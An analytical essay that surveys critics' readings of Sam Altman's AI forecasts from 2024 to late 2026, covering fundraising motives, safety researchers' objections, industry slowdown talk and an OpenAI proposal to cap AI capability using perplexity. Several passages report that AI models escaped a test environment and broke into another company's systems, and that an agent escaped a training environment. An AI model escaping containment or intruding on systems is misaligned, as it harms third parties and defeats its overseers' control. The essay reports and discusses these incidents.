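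The dates of the first three essays look suspicious at first glance because each came out less than two months before OpenAI announced a large funding round or investment plan. Altman posted *The Intelligence Age* on September 23, 2024, nine days before OpenAI announced $6.6 billion in funding at a $157 billion valuation in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024). *Reflections* came out on January 5, 2025, sixteen days before OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. *Three Observations* followed on February 9, fifty days before OpenAI announced another $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025).

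*The Gentle Singularity* fits this pattern less neatly, because it came ten weeks after the $40 billion round. OpenAI was also raising money so often that almost any essay would have preceded a deal. An essay posted on a random day between the October and March announcements would have come, on average, about seven weeks before the next announcement. Altman's two essays in that period came about two weeks and seven weeks before, which is not much closer than chance.

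Investors negotiate large rounds before a company announces them, so those in the $6.6 billion round announced on October 2 had probably made most of their decision before *The Intelligence Age* came out nine days earlier. The timing is weak evidence that Altman wrote the essay to close the deal, though the essay could still have helped with later rounds or the public mood. A message in which he planned an essay around a financing would be much better evidence. Such planning is plausible, given how he timed the 2015 open letter around his new lab.

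The essays' contents support the fundraising reading more than their dates do. Altman's warning about building too little infrastructure and his case for ever-growing investment are arguments for giving companies like his more money. These arguments mattered because investors were paying for OpenAI's expected growth. Fortune (2024) calculated that OpenAI's October valuation was 13 times its projected revenue for the next year, compared with 5.3 times for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

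In May 2025, Marcus told AFP that the Silicon Valley establishment had stopped giving Altman money and that his search for funds abroad was a sign of "desperation." AFP described Altman as having abandoned his calls for caution while he teamed up with Japan's SoftBank and Middle Eastern funds. OpenAI's later fundraising shows little sign of desperation. On March 31, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier. This doesn't refute the WeWork comparison, because that was a prediction about profits, and WeWork was also valued very highly before it fell.

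Many academics shared the suspicion. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quoted Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off." Kersting thought the companies' warnings served the same purpose, since a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes others dependent on that company.

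If both fear and optimism attract investors, the need for investment alone cannot explain why Altman moved from one to the other. A critic would also have to assume that his audience had changed. Warnings may have worked on the donors and researchers of 2015, while the people financing data centers in 2025 may have needed to hear that the future was safe and profitable. That assumption is plausible, but Marcus and Kersting do not defend it.

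Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI's future at Cambridge, suggested a milder explanation to Barfield. People who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies developing them, which may be why executives are more optimistic than academics. This would explain sincere confidence at OpenAI without assuming any plan to deceive investors. It explains less about Altman's own change, because he was already running the company when he wrote his more worried 2023 essay.

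### The safety researchers' objection

Other critics, who believed in superintelligence, accepted that Altman might build what he described but thought he had left out why it was dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went through *The Gentle Singularity* almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanked Altman for publishing it and said much of it was good, but thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine." Altman himself had held a similar view in 2015.

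Much of their disagreement is about adaptation. Altman wrote that people can adapt to almost anything, and cited the new jobs that followed the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz answered that people cannot adapt to some changes because, like decapitation, they kill, and that others leave people alive but without the resources to survive or compete. He also thought Altman promised little by writing that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. People did both three thousand years ago, so in his reading the reassurance means only that humans will still exist.

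Mowshowitz also thinks the industrial revolution is the wrong precedent. Earlier machines were tools, which left people free to move to work the machines could not do. A system better than people at everything would do the new jobs too. He applies the same reasoning to Altman's hope that humans and machines will merge. In chess, a human working with a computer could for a short period beat a computer alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them, but this gives the worker no reason to merge with a machine.

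Altman's plan was to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The first step, which Mowshowitz summarized as "solve alignment," names the problem without proposing a way to solve it. He found the second step in tension with the first, because AI systems that act on what humanity collectively wants cannot also give individual users a great deal of freedom to direct them, unless someone decides which wishes take priority. Altman left that decision to a conversation he wanted society to start soon. Mowshowitz complained that Altman effectively answered "you first" when he had the chance to join it himself.

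Mowshowitz was more forgiving about another omission. The journalist Matthew Yglesias wanted Altman to name the new policies that a much richer world could consider. Mowshowitz thought Altman had a good reason not to, because any such policy would involve painful trade-offs and naming it would attract attacks before anyone had to choose. This defense works for tax or welfare policy, which people can revise later, but not for alignment if a serious failure there would be permanent.

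Altman ended the essay by wishing that humanity would "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." Mowshowitz found it hard not to read this line, and much of the essay, as saying that all was well, "so don't regulate me." Given Altman's Senate testimony a month earlier, Mowshowitz was right about what Altman wanted from governments. But he may have read too much into the last line, which does not mention regulation and at least implies that the path could be rough.

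In the essay's defense, Altman was writing a short forecast for the public and did not present it as a research program. He wrote that some things would "go really wrong" and put alignment ahead of wide distribution. Mowshowitz granted that his own questions were not the point of the essay, but argued that the singularity could stay gentle only if someone answered them correctly. That seems right, since the title, "The Gentle Singularity," is a prediction that it will be gentle.

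Safety researchers disagreed about whether Altman had defined the alignment problem well, particularly his emphasis on long-term wants and his example of social media feeds. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, worried more that developers would be unable to give a superintelligence any chosen goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, replied that aligning a system to a long-term goal requires being able to align it to some goal. He thought Altman was "wildly optimistic" but had the right target. Lifland answered that the social media example still gave the wrong impression.

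Ladish is right about the definition, which covers Lifland's worry, but Altman's example is misleading for a reason Mowshowitz explained. A feed that keeps people scrolling does what its company wants. Engineers know how to make one that serves users better, but the company has chosen not to. The example therefore shows a failure of business incentives, whereas Lifland was worried about engineers who want to control a system and cannot. A reader who knows the problem only from this essay would probably think it much easier than it is.

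### Whether his views changed at all

On a charitable reading of the essays, Altman never changed his mind: he always thought superintelligence could be wonderful or catastrophic, and he emphasized the wonderful side once years of releasing products had convinced him that society could cope. He once said that the good case was so good that describing it made a person sound crazy, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us." His 2015 posts also mentioned the upside. But few people outside OpenAI have defended his consistency at any length, and this reading rests mostly on his own words.

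The economic commentator James Pethokoukis, who favors faster technological progress, came closest to a friendly outside reading. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he called himself "baseline sympathetic" to the idea of a gentle transition, because important technologies have usually been slow to raise productivity after leaving the laboratory. He still thought Altman had timed the essay to counter public anxiety. Amodei had recently warned of 20 percent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts.

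Pethokoukis defended Altman's claim that the transition would be gentle more than his prediction of a singularity. He doubted Altman's short timeline and saw no sign of it in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. His historical argument partly undercuts Altman's forecast, because if AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did, the 2030s will be calmer than the essay predicts but also much less wondrous. The argument is also about jobs and productivity, so it gives no reason to worry less about a system escaping human control.

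Truthdig's hostile *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) also finds Altman consistent, arguing that he has long regarded the replacement of humanity as the good outcome. Its evidence is mainly from 2016 and 2017. In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge," Altman guessed that humans would either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario." In a 2016 interview, he had said that without a merge, humans and AI would come into conflict and one would enslave the other. He added that he would love the "full-on-crazy version," in which people upload their brains to the cloud. In 2018, he signed up with Nectome, a startup that hoped to make this possible.

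Truthdig argues that a digital mind is not a member of *Homo sapiens*, so humanity would be extinct if everyone uploaded. On this reading, Altman is offering two kinds of extinction and recommending one. The quotations do show that he was thinking about something far stranger than the "plug in" of *The Gentle Singularity*, and most readers of that essay would not have guessed it.

But the conclusion depends on two assumptions that Altman did not make. He wrote in "The Merge" that merging could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, but Truthdig dismisses the milder ones as not what he really meant. Truthdig also assumes that a person who uploads their mind does not survive. Altman evidently thinks they do, since he wanted to upload his own. Philosophers disagree about this, and he may be wrong, but if he hopes to live on in a computer, he is not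 hoping for human extinction as he understands it.

Both accounts are hard to reconcile with Altman's remark in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that a good outcome "is not the default case." The friendly account is right that he saw the upside and the danger from the beginning, but it doesn't explain why he went from saying a good outcome would take special effort to forecasting a manageable transition by 2025. If his experience with ChatGPT persuaded him, he did change his mind, and for a reason he could have explained. That experience would be limited evidence, though, since everything OpenAI had released by then was weaker than the systems he had feared.

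The hostile reading, that Altman saw human replacement as the goal all along, does not easily explain why he called machine intelligence a threat to humanity in 2015 and asked governments to restrain it. He proposed merging with machines as an escape from that threat, and in 2016 he thought people who did not merge would face conflict or slavery. By *The Gentle Singularity* he treated merging as optional, but he did not explain what had made it safe to refuse.

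## How critics read his statements of 2026, when the warnings returned

In the spring of 2026 Altman still sounded mostly optimistic. In *Our principles*, which he wrote for OpenAI on April 26, he looked forward to flourishing on a scale hard to imagine today. He added that this outcome was "not guaranteed" and that power might end up in few hands.

A week later Marcus (2026) posted "Altman's bait-and-switch" on X, above another user's complaint that Altman "basically admits" to having run a confidence game about the singularity for years and had pivoted once it became inconvenient. Marcus had already accused Altman of hype, and was now also accusing him of dropping the promise of a singularity. Altman was making that promise again within three months.

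### "In the singularity"

On July 25 Altman said on the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world." A few days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two models escaped a closed environment during an internal security test and broke into another company's systems. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people called the incident a marketing stunt. That seems unlikely, since the other company confirmed the intrusion and it made OpenAI's security look poor.

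Two University of Sydney researchers, Riemer and Peter (2026), made the fullest objection to the remark in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They judged it by the 1993 definition of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, runaway self-improvement by machines that exceed human intelligence. They argued that OpenAI's systems neither improve themselves nor surpass people in any general sense. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, stay fixed after training, so the model that broke into the other company learned nothing from doing it. A smarter model requires another training run, which people start and supply with data. They also argued that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

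Riemer and Peter's argument about self-improvement is weaker than it looks. A model can contribute to self-improvement without rewriting itself while running, by writing the code and running the experiments that produce its successor. The two granted that models already do some of this work but stressed that people still begin each round. By November, Amodei was worried enough about how long people would keep doing so that he imposed a waiting period on Anthropic's own research.

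The critics were right that Altman was not using Vinge's definition, but he had openly described a gradual singularity a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that if a gradual singularity begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, any new capability can count as a sign that it has arrived. That makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, which helps a company with new capabilities to announce.

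Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping a test environment was only part of what a singularity would involve. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were trying to complete a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down. That is a good reason to reject the word "singularity", but it is less reassuring about the danger. Altman argued in 2015 that a machine could do great harm while pursuing an assigned goal in a way nobody had foreseen, and the July incident was a small example of this.

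By late August Altman sounded more worried. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported on an interview with the podcaster David Senra in which Altman warned that a handful of companies or people might come to control AI and leave everyone else without a say. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* added that he was concerned about AI acting autonomously and escaping human control. It also reported a belief that he was alluding to Amodei, a reading that came up repeatedly that autumn.

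### The September slowdown

Public alarm rose in the second week of September, after an Anthropic employee warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives." On September 11, Altman gave Fortune an hour-long interview, which Shontell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. He said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. He called OpenAI's planned stock listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not happen until 2027. He also alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down while safety work caught up.

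When Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly, Altman backed it the same day. He then described his own fears on X. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, quoted him as saying that AI progress "could go very badly" in two ways. Humans could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. He said that avoiding both meant following a "narrow middle path."

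The path is narrow because remedies for one danger can worsen the other. An authority strong enough to stop a dangerous project anywhere would itself hold a great deal of power, while spreading powerful AI widely makes dangerous projects harder to stop. Altman had already worried about concentrated power in his 2025 essays. In September he returned to the danger of AI itself, which he had mostly treated in those essays as a technical problem that developers would solve.

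OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an AI agent escaped a training environment, and later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost," Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. That assessment of the cost is OpenAI's own, but a pause is still better evidence of concern than another essay, because a company that only wanted to look careful had easier ways to do it.

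One group of critics, chatbot subscribers, took the slowdown talk seriously and sued over it on September 18. They accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI of an illegal agreement among competitors, based on their leaders' public support for slowing development. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

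Marcus thinks Altman's promises are too big to keep, but the subscribers behind the suit fear that he will keep this one and leave them with worse products. Several executives can publicly favor the same policy without having agreed on anything, and OpenAI had its own reason to pause. Altman's hint to Fortune about a pact is more awkward for the defense than his support for Amodei's essay, but it is far from proving an agreement.

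### Which harms to accept

Three weeks after endorsing the slowdown, Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not trade those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) was one of the less friendly responses. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) included his view that the world should not accept "catastrophic risks," a qualification without which the remark sounds worse.

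Together, the two halves are consistent with what he said in September. Most people accept ordinary harms from useful technologies, such as cars, that they would not accept from a technology that might end civilization. But it is hard to tell the two kinds of harm apart in time. In July a hack, which Altman listed among the tolerable harms, was also a case of AI systems escaping from where their developers meant to keep them.

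In the same interview, Altman distanced himself from Anthropic, saying that the two companies still differed significantly on regulation, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. He said he understood why some people want a single lab to control such a dangerous technology and distribute the benefits, but he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off." An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company's proposed rules covered only the most advanced systems. That autumn, Altman gave his staff a starker version of the single-lab approach when he described three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs," the chips that run AI.

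In early November Altman wrote on X that humans must never cede control to superintelligence, and that OpenAI opposed any future in which people only do the tasks that AI systems choose to reward. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, called the argument incoherent. O'Shei wrote that AI already sets the terms, because software developers who refuse to use AI tools lose jobs and promotions to colleagues who use them, and that OpenAI encourages people to use its products as much as possible. This blurs a distinction, since employers are the ones rewarding the use of AI today, and they could decide otherwise. But O'Shei has found a real gap in Altman's position, because people could lose much of their say over the future through a long series of business decisions, without any machine seizing control.

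Altman told the New York Times on November 18 that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). A week later, Axios reported that top AI executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) took "top AI executives" to mean mostly OpenAI and called the framing uncharitable at best. He also quoted the commentator Andrew Curran, who thought some of Altman's recent remarks were "thinly veiled jabs" at Amodei. Amodei rejected the accusation, and Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

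### The proposal of November 30

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with Brockman, came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. The essay rests on two principles:

1. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow.
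2. Before developers pass each new threshold of capability, they should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards in place.

The first principle applies even to AI that does what people want. Altman and Brockman's reason, which Reece (2026) quoted in *Today's AI safety posts*, is that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." Tying the limits to human abilities also leaves room for Altman's old idea of a merge, since people with enhanced minds could presumably supervise a smarter machine.

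The second principle is closer to what Altman asked for in 2023 than to his 2025 Senate testimony, in which he called a European-style system of prior approval "disastrous." A developer who must demonstrate safeguards before going further needs some form of approval. But Constantin noted that the essay does not say who would check, what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, or where the first threshold should be. It says only that this threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

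Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the two principles as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is slightly unfair, because a developer could fail to meet the criterion of being able to monitor a model. But it is accurate in that the proposal would have forbidden nothing on the day it appeared.

Landymore (2026) was more sarcastic in Futurism's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, comparing the news to a headline from The Onion and writing, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." OpenAI's answer is that one cautious lab would fall behind the others, so the rules have to be shared. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why OpenAI named no limit for itself in the meantime. Hours earlier, Amodei had announced specific limits for his own company. Anthropic was delaying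 the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei admitted that the 14-day wait was much shorter than the 60 days he had called for.

Reece thought Amodei was worried about how fast AI advances, and Altman about how much smarter than people it should get. A ceiling on intelligence restricts no company until one reaches it, whereas a speed limit applies from the first day.

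To apply a ceiling, developers also need a metric. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed about a week earlier when he published the company's scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it equals exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model assigns to each actual next token. A score of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better.

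Safety researchers had welcomed Pachocki's disclosure. Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation organization METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits, and Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thanked OpenAI and urged other labs to publish their scores, but saw two problems. One is that scores from different model families are hard to compare, partly because the models divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. The first has a perplexity of about 2.7 and the second about 3.5. Developers could correct for this by measuring the loss per character, though differences in training data would remain.

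He also raises a more serious problem for the proposal. Perplexity captures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity ceiling set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

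In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) objects to measuring intelligence this way. He cites *Three Observations* as a plain statement of the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and argues that nobody has justified it. Riemer and Peter raise the same doubt with their point about the missing ladder. However, a workable limit may not need a theory of intelligence. Regulators could restrict systems that do particular dangerous things, or that people can no longer monitor, without ranking them against humans.

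In his essay of December 4, Mowshowitz says he thinks most AI leaders know that handing control to AI is a bad plan but have no better one, so they speak vaguely about democracy and hope someone will work something out. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Altman and Brockman came close to this position when they said they would rather never build it than lose control, but they treated that as a last resort, and Mowshowitz doubts that there are other workable options.

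### Whether the earlier readings predicted the turn

In 2026, as OpenAI prepared to offer shares to the public, Altman called the listing ill-timed and told investors that he might defy them. Someone who thought he said whatever would sell might have expected him to stay optimistic. Marcus and Kersting hold that warnings sell too, which would explain the change, but their view would have explained more optimism equally well, so it did not predict what happened. Safety is also a more flattering reason to postpone a listing than weak demand. If OpenAI goes public in 2027 with no limit in force and Altman stops talking about one, critics will have a much better case for suspecting that he cited safety for commercial reasons.

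The lobbying reading explains the form of his proposals better than their timing. In 2025 OpenAI had asked Washington for a voluntary partnership in place of binding rules, and in the autumn of 2026 AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House. The November proposal has no enforcement and relies on a measure that OpenAI had just promoted. But the commercial motive may have reversed since 2023, when critics accused OpenAI, then a market leader, of trying to keep smaller companies out. By November 2026, according to Axios, many people saw Anthropic as leading at the frontier, and a shared limit is attractive to a company that is behind. This would explain Altman's jabs at Amodei, but not why OpenAI stopped its own training in September.

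One would expect that pause if Altman was responding to evidence. In 2023 he wrote that OpenAI would change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and an AI agent escaping during training is the kind of event that should shift it. The July break-in fits this reading less well, because his most enthusiastic remark of the year came out only days later, though he may have recorded the interview before the disclosure. The August podcast supports the reading slightly, since he was already saying he worried about AI escaping control before the public alarm of September. The effect of the incidents is still hard to separate from that of public pressure, because both grew over the same weeks.

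The view that Altman had always seen both the upside and the danger fits his 2026 statements, which mixed the two all year. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* does the same, describing the company as "optimistic about AI" but also "clear-eyed about the risks." The new policy is harder to reconcile with this view. *The Gentle Singularity* proposed no ceiling on superintelligence once developers had solved alignment, but seventeen months later Altman wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might need one.
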